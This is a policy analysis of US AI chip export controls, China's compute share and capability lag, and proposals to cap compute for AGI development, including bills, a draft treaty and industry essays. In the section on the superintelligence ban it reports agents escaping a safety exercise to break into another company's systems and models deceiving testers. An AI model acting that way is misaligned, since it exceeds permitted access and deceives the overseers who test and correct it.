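BIS is small for the job. In 2025 it had a budget of about $191 million for all its work, not just AI chips, and about a dozen export control officers abroad, only one of whom covered Southeast Asia and Australia. The Chip Security Act would not change this much. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, puts the added work at the equivalent of 10 full-time employees and the total cost at $12 million through 2031. Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, so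 officials would have to rely on exporters and chipmakers for most of the checking.

Insiders are another source of information. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their reports, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report. This seems a cheap way to find cases that location software would miss, because a smuggling scheme needs warehouse staff, accountants and drivers, who could report it. BIS would still need people to investigate the reports.

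### Why the effect on China is hard to measure

Smuggling matters less if the controls still slow Chinese developers, but nobody can observe what those developers would have achieved without the controls. If the best Chinese model is six months behind the best American one, the controls may have caused all, some or none of the gap.

Comparing the years before and after the controls doesn't help much in measuring their effect, because the demand for chips, the number of developers and the amount of money in AI all changed at almost the same time as the rules. BIS issued its first broad chip controls in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month.

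The controls never cut off all supply, because Chinese companies could still buy some chips legally and rent better ones abroad. A House committee concluded that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. If so, DeepSeek's success is evidence that companies can evade the controls, and it doesn't establish that a developer can do without American chips. Beijing's own limits on imports also make the controls' effect harder to measure, because they caused some of the shortage in 2026.

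Tang and Tran add that the US government has never settled whether it wants to cap China's capability, slow its progress or influence how it develops. A six-month gap might count as success under one of these aims and failure under another.

### China's share of computing power

ChinaTalk added up the computing power available to Chinese companies from all sources in early 2026.

| Source | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
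|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| All sources | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

China's share of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents is about an eighth. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, inferred from what Chinese models need, gives nearly the same total. The 96 percent American share in Stanford's AI Index isn't comparable, because the index counts chips by designer.

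BIS restricted renting, the largest source in the table, in November 2026. If the rule works, China's share should fall noticeably in 2027 unless domestic production makes up for the loss.

ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the stronger 910C since early 2024, together equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. These figures overstate how many chips China's factories can produce. Each 910C contains two processor dies, so these chips required about 1.9 million dies, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that Taiwan's TSMC had made more than 2 million for Huawei through intermediaries, apparently in breach of the rules. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026.

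Even that plan is small compared with demand. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculated that a million H200s would raise the computing power installed in China in 2026 by 250 percent compared with domestic chips alone. This implies that China's chipmakers together would add about as much computing power as 400,000 H200s. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered 2 million H200s.

### The capability gap

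Estimated gaps between Chinese and American models are much smaller than the difference in computing power might suggest. Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag for open-weight models compares them with closed models, though it is often quoted as China's lag. In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The UK government's AI Security Institute put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks in 2026.

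Stanford's AI Index found the smallest gap, with the best American model leading the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent in March 2026. The ranking it used was based on users' votes between pairs of answers. Users can't easily judge difficult work, so such a ranking may understate the differences between strong models.

The US government's tests found larger differences. In September 2025 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, reported that the best American model it tested solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. It later judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but still behind the leading American models. CAISI is in the same department as BIS, and BIS has an interest in the result, but the British findings point in the same direction.

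A short lag is compatible with a large disadvantage in computing power, because the frontier moves so fast. If the leader's effective compute, counting both larger runs and better methods, grows by a factor of g each year, a rival with r times less is behind by

lag in years = ln r ÷ ln g.

If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and better methods add a factor of three, effective compute grows 15-fold a year (g = 15). Even a control that cut a rival's compute to an eighth of the leader's would then leave the rival only about nine months behind. A lag of four to seven months corresponds to 2.5 to 5 times less effective compute. On these assumptions, Chinese developers do somewhat better than their share of the world's chips would predict, perhaps because of distillation, good engineering or concentrating on fewer models.

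### Training costs and what developers report

DeepSeek reported that training V3 cost about $5.6 million. This figure was the rental price of the chips for the final run and left out experiments, salaries and the purchase of the hardware. A low training cost doesn't by itself show that chip controls failed, as many readers concluded, because a company that can't get more chips will also report a low cost. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a supporter of the controls, argued in January 2025 that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the usual fall in prices. If he is right, DeepSeek's efficiency is no evidence that scarcity made Chinese engineers unusually inventive.

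Chinese developers have often complained of a shortage of compute. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that the problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek blamed the model's narrower world knowledge on having used less training compute than its leading rivals. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 percent or less.

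Developers who want chips have a reason to exaggerate the shortage. But they also have to impress investors and a government that would like to hear that Chinese technology is catching up, so an admission of a shortage in a technical paper deserves some weight. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which would earn more without the controls, has called them a failure.

### Two readings of the evidence

On one reading, the controls are constraining Chinese developers, and their effect will grow. These developers have a fraction of America's computing power, admit that this holds them back, and ordered far more H200s than Chinese chipmakers could replace with their own chips. They have kept up so far by using stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips, which officials are now restricting. In the earlier example, if American training runs keep growing fivefold a year while Chinese runs only double, the lag should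 lengthen by about four months each year.

This reading can be tested. If the lag is still four to seven months at the end of 2028, after American training runs have grown many times larger and the supply of smuggled and rented chips has shrunk, computing power matters less than supporters of the controls believe. A Huawei chip that matched Nvidia's current products in large numbers would also be evidence against their view. The defence bill may make the test clearer. Eastland reports that, besides the Chip Security Act, the bill includes the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would now block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would tighten the limits on chipmaking equipment.

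The other reading is that the controls mainly encourage substitution and efficiency while the gap stays small. China now has about ten companies making AI chips, and they have a captive market that they might never have won from Nvidia. Its developers have learned to train good models with less computing power. American Action Forum compares the controls to those of the Western allies in the Cold War, which delayed the Soviet bloc's access to technology but didn't prevent it.

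A widening gap would count against this view. So would signs that Chinese companies still choose American chips whenever both governments allow it, which would mean the substitutes are poor. The orders for H200s are already some evidence of this. Another weakness of the efficiency argument is that American developers can read DeepSeek's published methods and apply them with many more chips.

The evidence from 2026 fits the first reading somewhat better on computing power and the second on capability. One would expect this if the controls delay Chinese developers by some months and the delay has not yet grown.

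### Slowing a rival and slowing AGI

All these measures compare China with the United States, so they don't measure whether export controls will delay AGI. If an American company is going to build AGI first, a control that puts a Chinese laboratory a year further behind changes who builds the second AGI but not when the first is built.

The controls also do little to reduce the world's supply of computing power. While chips are scarce, an H200 that Nvidia can't sell in China goes to another customer, perhaps one training a larger model. If China responds by building extra chip factories, the world may end up with more AI chips than it would have had without the controls.

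The controls could slow everyone indirectly. American developers with a more secure lead might take more time over testing, and chipmakers with less revenue might spend less on research. The opposite effects are just as easy to imagine, since a government that has made sacrifices to gain a lead may press its companies to use it. To tell whether the controls had slowed AGI development, an evaluator would have to check whether the size of the largest training runs anywhere and the abilities of the best model from any country had both grown more slowly than they would have without the controls.

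## Proposals for wider limits on compute for AGI development

Several recent proposals would restrict computing power much further than current export controls do. Some would keep China, or terrorists, further behind the leading American companies. Others would slow or stop AGI development everywhere, including in the United States. Both kinds often use the same tools, such as chip tracking.

These proposals can be compared by what each would limit, who would measure it, whether it would bind laboratories in the proposer's own country, and what would happen if one state stayed out.

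### Keeping rivals behind

In *2028* (2026), a policy paper published that May, Anthropic argues for a larger American lead. It wants policymakers to tighten the controls on advanced chips, disrupt Chinese developers' distillation of American models, and speed up the use of AI in democracies. It thinks that acting now on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

Anthropic fears that the Chinese government would use the most capable models for repression and war. It also argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without enough testing, and that the United States could have more productive safety talks with China from a strong position. According to Anthropic, only 3 of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025.

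The paper cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier example, an 11-fold advantage is worth a lead of

ln 11 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.89 years,

or a little under 11 months. A 12-month lead takes a 15-fold advantage and a 24-month lead takes a 225-fold one. Anthropic has an answer to this, which is that more compute also pays for more experiments, and these produce better training methods. For a 12-month lead, the better methods would have to make American compute about 1.4 times as productive as Chinese compute. For 24 months, the factor would be about 20. The shorter lead seems achievable, but the longer one is hard to believe while Chinese developers keep publishing good methods of their own.

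Tang and Hu (2026) argue in *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests* that Anthropic is protecting its own profits. They write in a Chinese state newspaper, which has its own interest, and controls that help Anthropic could still be good policy. But the May paper does propose limits on Chinese laboratories and none on Anthropic's own training.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a nonproliferation policy to keep AI that can serve as a weapon away from "rogue actors", such as terrorists. It models the controls on those for fissile material and chemical weapons. Governments would know where advanced chips are and make sure that only legitimate users get them, and developers would guard their weights against theft.

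Hendrycks and his co-authors rely mainly on deterrence to restrain rival powers such as China. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres. They think this threat already exists. It would restrain American laboratories as well as Chinese ones, through fear of attack rather than law.

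Such a bid would be hard to recognise. A foreign intelligence service would have to decide when a commercial training run had become an attempt at dominance, with as little outward evidence of purpose as an exporter has. A government that guesses wrong could start a war, which is a much worse outcome than an exporter's lost sale.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 would apply to American companies first. It followed an incident in July in which over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for answers to their assignment (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The sponsors also point out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause development if it outpaced their safeguards,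 and they accuse the companies of doing nothing meaningful to keep those promises (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, which the sponsors define broadly enough to include AI that only matches people. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the ban extends to systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. Some models have already deceived their testers in experiments, so the ban, read literally, could cover products on sale. Sanders and Casar's summary describes a milder approach, in which a new cabinet-level agency would supervise the removal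 of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of a system only if it was a superintelligence.

The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until the agency was running and had written its rules. After that, developers would have to submit a plan before starting work and get final approval before releasing a model publicly. A company training a model in Texas with American staff would therefore need the government's permission, which export law cannot require.

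The sponsors' summary doesn't give an amount of training compute for either the ban or the pause. Developers couldn't tell from it whether their next models would count as advanced, and the agency that might settle the question wouldn't exist when the pause began. A compute threshold would be the obvious way to fill this gap.

The penalties make the gap more serious. A person who violated or tried to evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty", presumably meaning dissolution. The sponsors compare the prison term to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Twenty years is also the maximum under ECRA for a wilful breach of export controls. Courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, so a clear line would help the sponsors as well as the companies.

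The bill would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world through international agreements, coordination with allies, and "policies such as export controls". As summarised, it names no item, country or licence requirement for these controls, so BIS would still have to write the rule. But the bill would help BIS justify the rule legally, because ECRA lets it control exports to further foreign policy, and preventing superintelligence abroad would then be part of that policy by statute.

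The American pause would begin whether or not China agreed to one. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry regulates itself by voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a fair answer to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it doesn't address the worry about pausing without China. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants a deal between Trump and Xi, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but called for a more measured approach.

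### The data-centre moratorium

An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), contains an export ban. Sanders introduced it in March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez supported it in the House. The bill would also stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre in the United States until Congress passed laws requiring the government to review AI products before release, sharing the economic gains with workers, and protecting communities near data centres.

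A site would count as an AI data centre if it could draw more than 20 megawatts and had the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. A site of any size would also count if its owner used it to develop or run AI models "at scale". The second test matters because newer chips perform more operations for the same power. About 6,500 B200s can match the computing power of 16,300 H100s, which is enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 180 days, and could probably run on less than 20 megawatts.

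From the day the bill became law, the Commerce Department would have to prohibit exports, reexports and in-country transfers of computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, if the hardware was for an AI data centre or for training or running models at scale. The hardware includes any product containing a chip, whatever its speed, so the ban would also apply to slower chips designed to fall just under a limit, like Nvidia's H20. The bill doesn't define "at scale", so exporters would have to judge what it means.

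Hardly any country would qualify for chip exports at first. The American laws that serve as the standard would have to ensure that new data centres create union jobs, receive no government subsidy and don't raise electricity bills. A country could have the strictest AI safety rules in the world and still fail because it subsidises data centres. This makes the export ban a weak incentive for safety laws, since a foreign government would have to adopt much of Sanders's economic programme to get chips.

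However, the bill would limit the world's computing power more than any existing export control does. American companies couldn't install new AI chips at home and American chipmakers couldn't sell them to most of the world, so the supply would grow only through Chinese chips and sales to the few countries that qualified. Existing data centres could keep training, so a company that already had 200,000 H100s could repeatedly complete runs of 10²⁶ operations, each in about 15 days.

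### A treaty with a cap on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, wants governments to stop the training itself. In its *Summary* (2026), MIRI describes catastrophe as the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty based on that assumption. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, each with a veto, and a technical body would run it day to day.

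The draft defines superintelligence as a system that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability nobody can test safely. It therefore presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is intended to produce superintelligence. Inspectors then only have to measure compute, without proving what the developer intended.

The table lists the draft's limits and how long each amount of training would take, assuming H100s do 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed. Scher and colleagues make the same assumption and call it realistic but optimistic.

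| Operations | What the draft requires | H100-days | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Nothing | 117 | 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Monitoring and approval | 1,170 | 73 days |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Monitoring and approval for new models; a ban on further training of existing ones | 11,700 | 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ | A ban | More than 11,700 | More than 2 years |

The last two columns are calculated from the top of each range, except in the final row. Using 16-bit numbers at 40 percent of its peak speed, one H100 would take about 29,300 days to reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 16,300 H100s could reach it in less than two days.

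The cap is a hundredth of the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations and less than a third of the compute DeepSeek used for V3. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. People could keep using those models but couldn't improve them much. In the earlier example, someone with a frontier model's weights trains it further with 1 percent of its original compute. Those 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations would be 12 times the limit on further training of existing models.

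Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by their capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict capabilities before training. They chose a low cap to allow for better algorithms, and they describe their numbers as guesses that need more study.

Some of the counting problems with compute thresholds also arise here. The draft's definition of a training run includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but doesn't explain whether several runs on the same model count together. It also doesn't mention the compute used to generate synthetic data, so a laboratory could use an existing frontier model to write the training text for a new model that stays below the cap. The technical body could prevent this, because runs above 10²² operations may use only methods on its approved list.

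Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about 253,000 TPP) would have to be in a facility declared to the technical body within 120 days. That threshold is roughly a fiftieth of the limit in BIS's rule on rented computing power. Chips would count as one group if they were in the same place, worked together, or had links faster than 25 gigabits a second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists but many universities and ordinary companies. These organizations could still own their chips, but some would have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely.

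**Inspection.** Inspectors would use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to check what the chips were doing. They could also slow the links between chips so that operators could run finished models but not train large ones. For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer would have to show the technical body its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. An American company would therefore need a Chinese inspector's approval for training runs in this range, all of which use less compute than DeepSeek-V3's did.

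The draft expected finished models to be easier to inspect, because those of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. It warned that if models could do so, the treaty would also have to limit what people run. By May 2026 Anthropic was describing AI as increasingly useful for developing its own successors, so a treaty signed now would probably need those limits and the more intrusive checks they require.

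**Research.** The draft would ban or monitor research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research on faster AI chips and on training across scattered sites. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that better algorithms would weaken the compute cap. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take only 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The cap would then allow models as capable as today's largest, and a single invention could bring that date closer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and others (2024) that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

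To enforce the ban, officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. The draft puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000. But tens of thousands of people attend the main AI conferences, and some of them could continue working alone on ordinary hardware. In the United States, a ban on publishing would also face the free-speech objections that Daniel Bernstein raised against controls on encryption code. Those objections would be stronger here because the ban would cover papers as well as programs.

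Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China also paused, a third country might still catch up in only a couple of years. Their first proposal for dealing with countries that stay out of the treaty is export controls. Members would apply a presumption of denial to sales of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, and a presumption of approval to chip sales among themselves. This would give governments that want chips a reason to join. Non-members could still rent chips inside the treaty area under the same monitoring.

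If denying chips failed, members could impose sanctions, sabotage the project or, as a last resort, destroy its hardware by force. Under the draft, members would agree not to treat such an attack as aggression. A non-member would not be bound by that agreement, and if it had nuclear weapons, a threat to attack its data centres might be either empty or extremely dangerous. A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but only after giving up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or letting inspectors see them destroyed.

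### Tools for setting the pace

Some people take a position between these, wanting the ability to slow development without committing to a ban. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, calls for tools to make this possible, as does "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published that September. Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, having the industry coordinate its pace, and seeking cooperation among governments. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

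These steps don't include a fixed limit on compute or capability. Evaluators inside a company can follow the company's experiments and see a model's abilities as they develop, which chip sellers can't do. But evaluators can work only where a company lets them in, and the company can withdraw a voluntary promise. Coordination among competitors might also breach antitrust law unless the government approves it.

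The essay can be reconciled with Anthropic's May paper. If American companies were 12 months ahead of China, they could slow down for most of that time to work on safety without being overtaken. They might not do so, because they also compete with one another. According to the findings in the U.S. Senate moratorium bill, both Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support in 2026 for slowing down if other countries did so too. That makes agreement with China the harder part of any plan to slow down.

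| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would measure it | Does it bind laboratories in the proposer's country? | What if one state stays out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's May paper | China's access to chips and to American models | US officials, chip sellers and AI developers | No | It could pass chips or computing power to China |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Rogue actors' access to chips and weights; any state's bid for dominance | Governments and their intelligence services | Only through the threat of sabotage | Rivals could sabotage its projects |
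| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced development | A new federal agency | Yes | American companies pause anyway |
| Data-centre moratorium | Construction, upgrades and hardware exports | The Energy and Commerce Departments | Yes, but they can train in existing data centres | It gets no American hardware for large-scale AI |
| MIRI draft treaty | Training compute, chip clusters and research | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Yes | It gets no chips and may face sanctions or attack |
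| Amodei's essay | The pace, with no fixed line | Evaluators inside the companies | Only those that agree | Its developers may catch up |

### Objections and replies

These proposals could concentrate power. A government that can monitor every large computer and forbid research has powers that a bad ruler could use for other purposes. The MIRI draft would also let two governments decide how much AI every other country may develop. Scher and colleagues accept the danger but think that continuing without a treaty is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. Anyone who expects superintelligence soon has reason to take that reply seriously, but someone who thinks it is decades away or impossible would be accepting the surveillance for very little benefit.

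Plans to keep rivals behind also concentrate power in the companies and country already ahead. Anthropic would rather democracies hold that power than the Chinese Communist Party. This preference is reasonable, but people in countries such as Brazil or India have no vote in the American elections that help decide how the United States uses it.

A long halt would deprive people of the medicines and other inventions that better models might produce. The MIRI draft tries to limit this loss by letting people run existing models and by allowing special permissions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Casar likewise said that his bill would leave many AI systems alone, and he praised AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. But a ban on general-purpose progress would still rule out anything that only a more general model could do, and the MIRI draft allows for a halt lasting decades.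 Whether that is worth it depends mostly on how likely one thinks catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey cited in the draft, 38 percent of researchers who had published at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect one with fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. On their assumptions, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach the cap in about 12 days, so a state could break the treaty with little risk of discovery. But those chips would need more than three years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 10,000 would need about four months. Inspectors are therefore much more likely to catch a training run of today's frontier size than one just above the cap. The low cap makes small violations less dangerous, provided that the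 research ban holds.

The draft's inspection rules are also weak, because a surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of the whole Executive Council. The United States or China could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory. To check on the other, each would have to rely on its own spies and on whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers protection and asylum.

**Resilience instead of nonproliferation.** The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the whole approach in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that the knowledge needed to build powerful models is already widespread and that the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling, so governments would need extreme measures to keep AI from spreading. They also think that restricting AI to a few companies makes society more fragile, because everyone then depends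 on the same models and safeguards. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse, for example by patching software faster and strengthening defences against disease.

Scher and colleagues reply that defence doesn't always win. A pathogen can be much cheaper to make than to stop, and even where defenders will eventually have the advantage, as perhaps in cybersecurity, attackers may have it first. Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about harms that arrive gradually and can be repaired, such as fraud or most cyberattacks. Their case is weaker for a single irreversible disaster, but they doubt that AI will suddenly cause one, and this is the main point on which the two sides disagree. For dangers in between, chip controls and better defences can work together. A chip control that delays an attacker by six months gives a hospital that long to repair its systems, though the delay achieves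 little if the hospital doesn't use the time.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead, Roll Call reports. Xi Jinping visited Washington the same week. On 25 September the US government announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement the following day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

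The announcement provided for talks and warnings but no limits on training. It still resembles the start of the path that Scher and colleagues recommend, which begins with confidence-building measures and adds restrictions as political support grows. Two days before the announcement, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for an agreement with Beijing on basic inspections and safety standards.

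According to Crowell & Moring, the new Democratic majorities in Congress will probably press for rules on frontier models and data centres after they take over in January 2027. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. But Trump can veto any bill, and few bills have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Sanders and his allies will also have to reintroduce their two bills, since both lapse when the current Congress ends.

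They will compete with other proposals from their own side. Khanna, who co-sponsored the superintelligence ban, plans a separate bill against models that can improve themselves, which would apply until federal safeguards were in place. Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. Quick action is much more likely on chip exports, because the chip measures in the annual defence bill could pass before the new Congress meets. Those measures would restrict what China can buy but would not limit American training runs.
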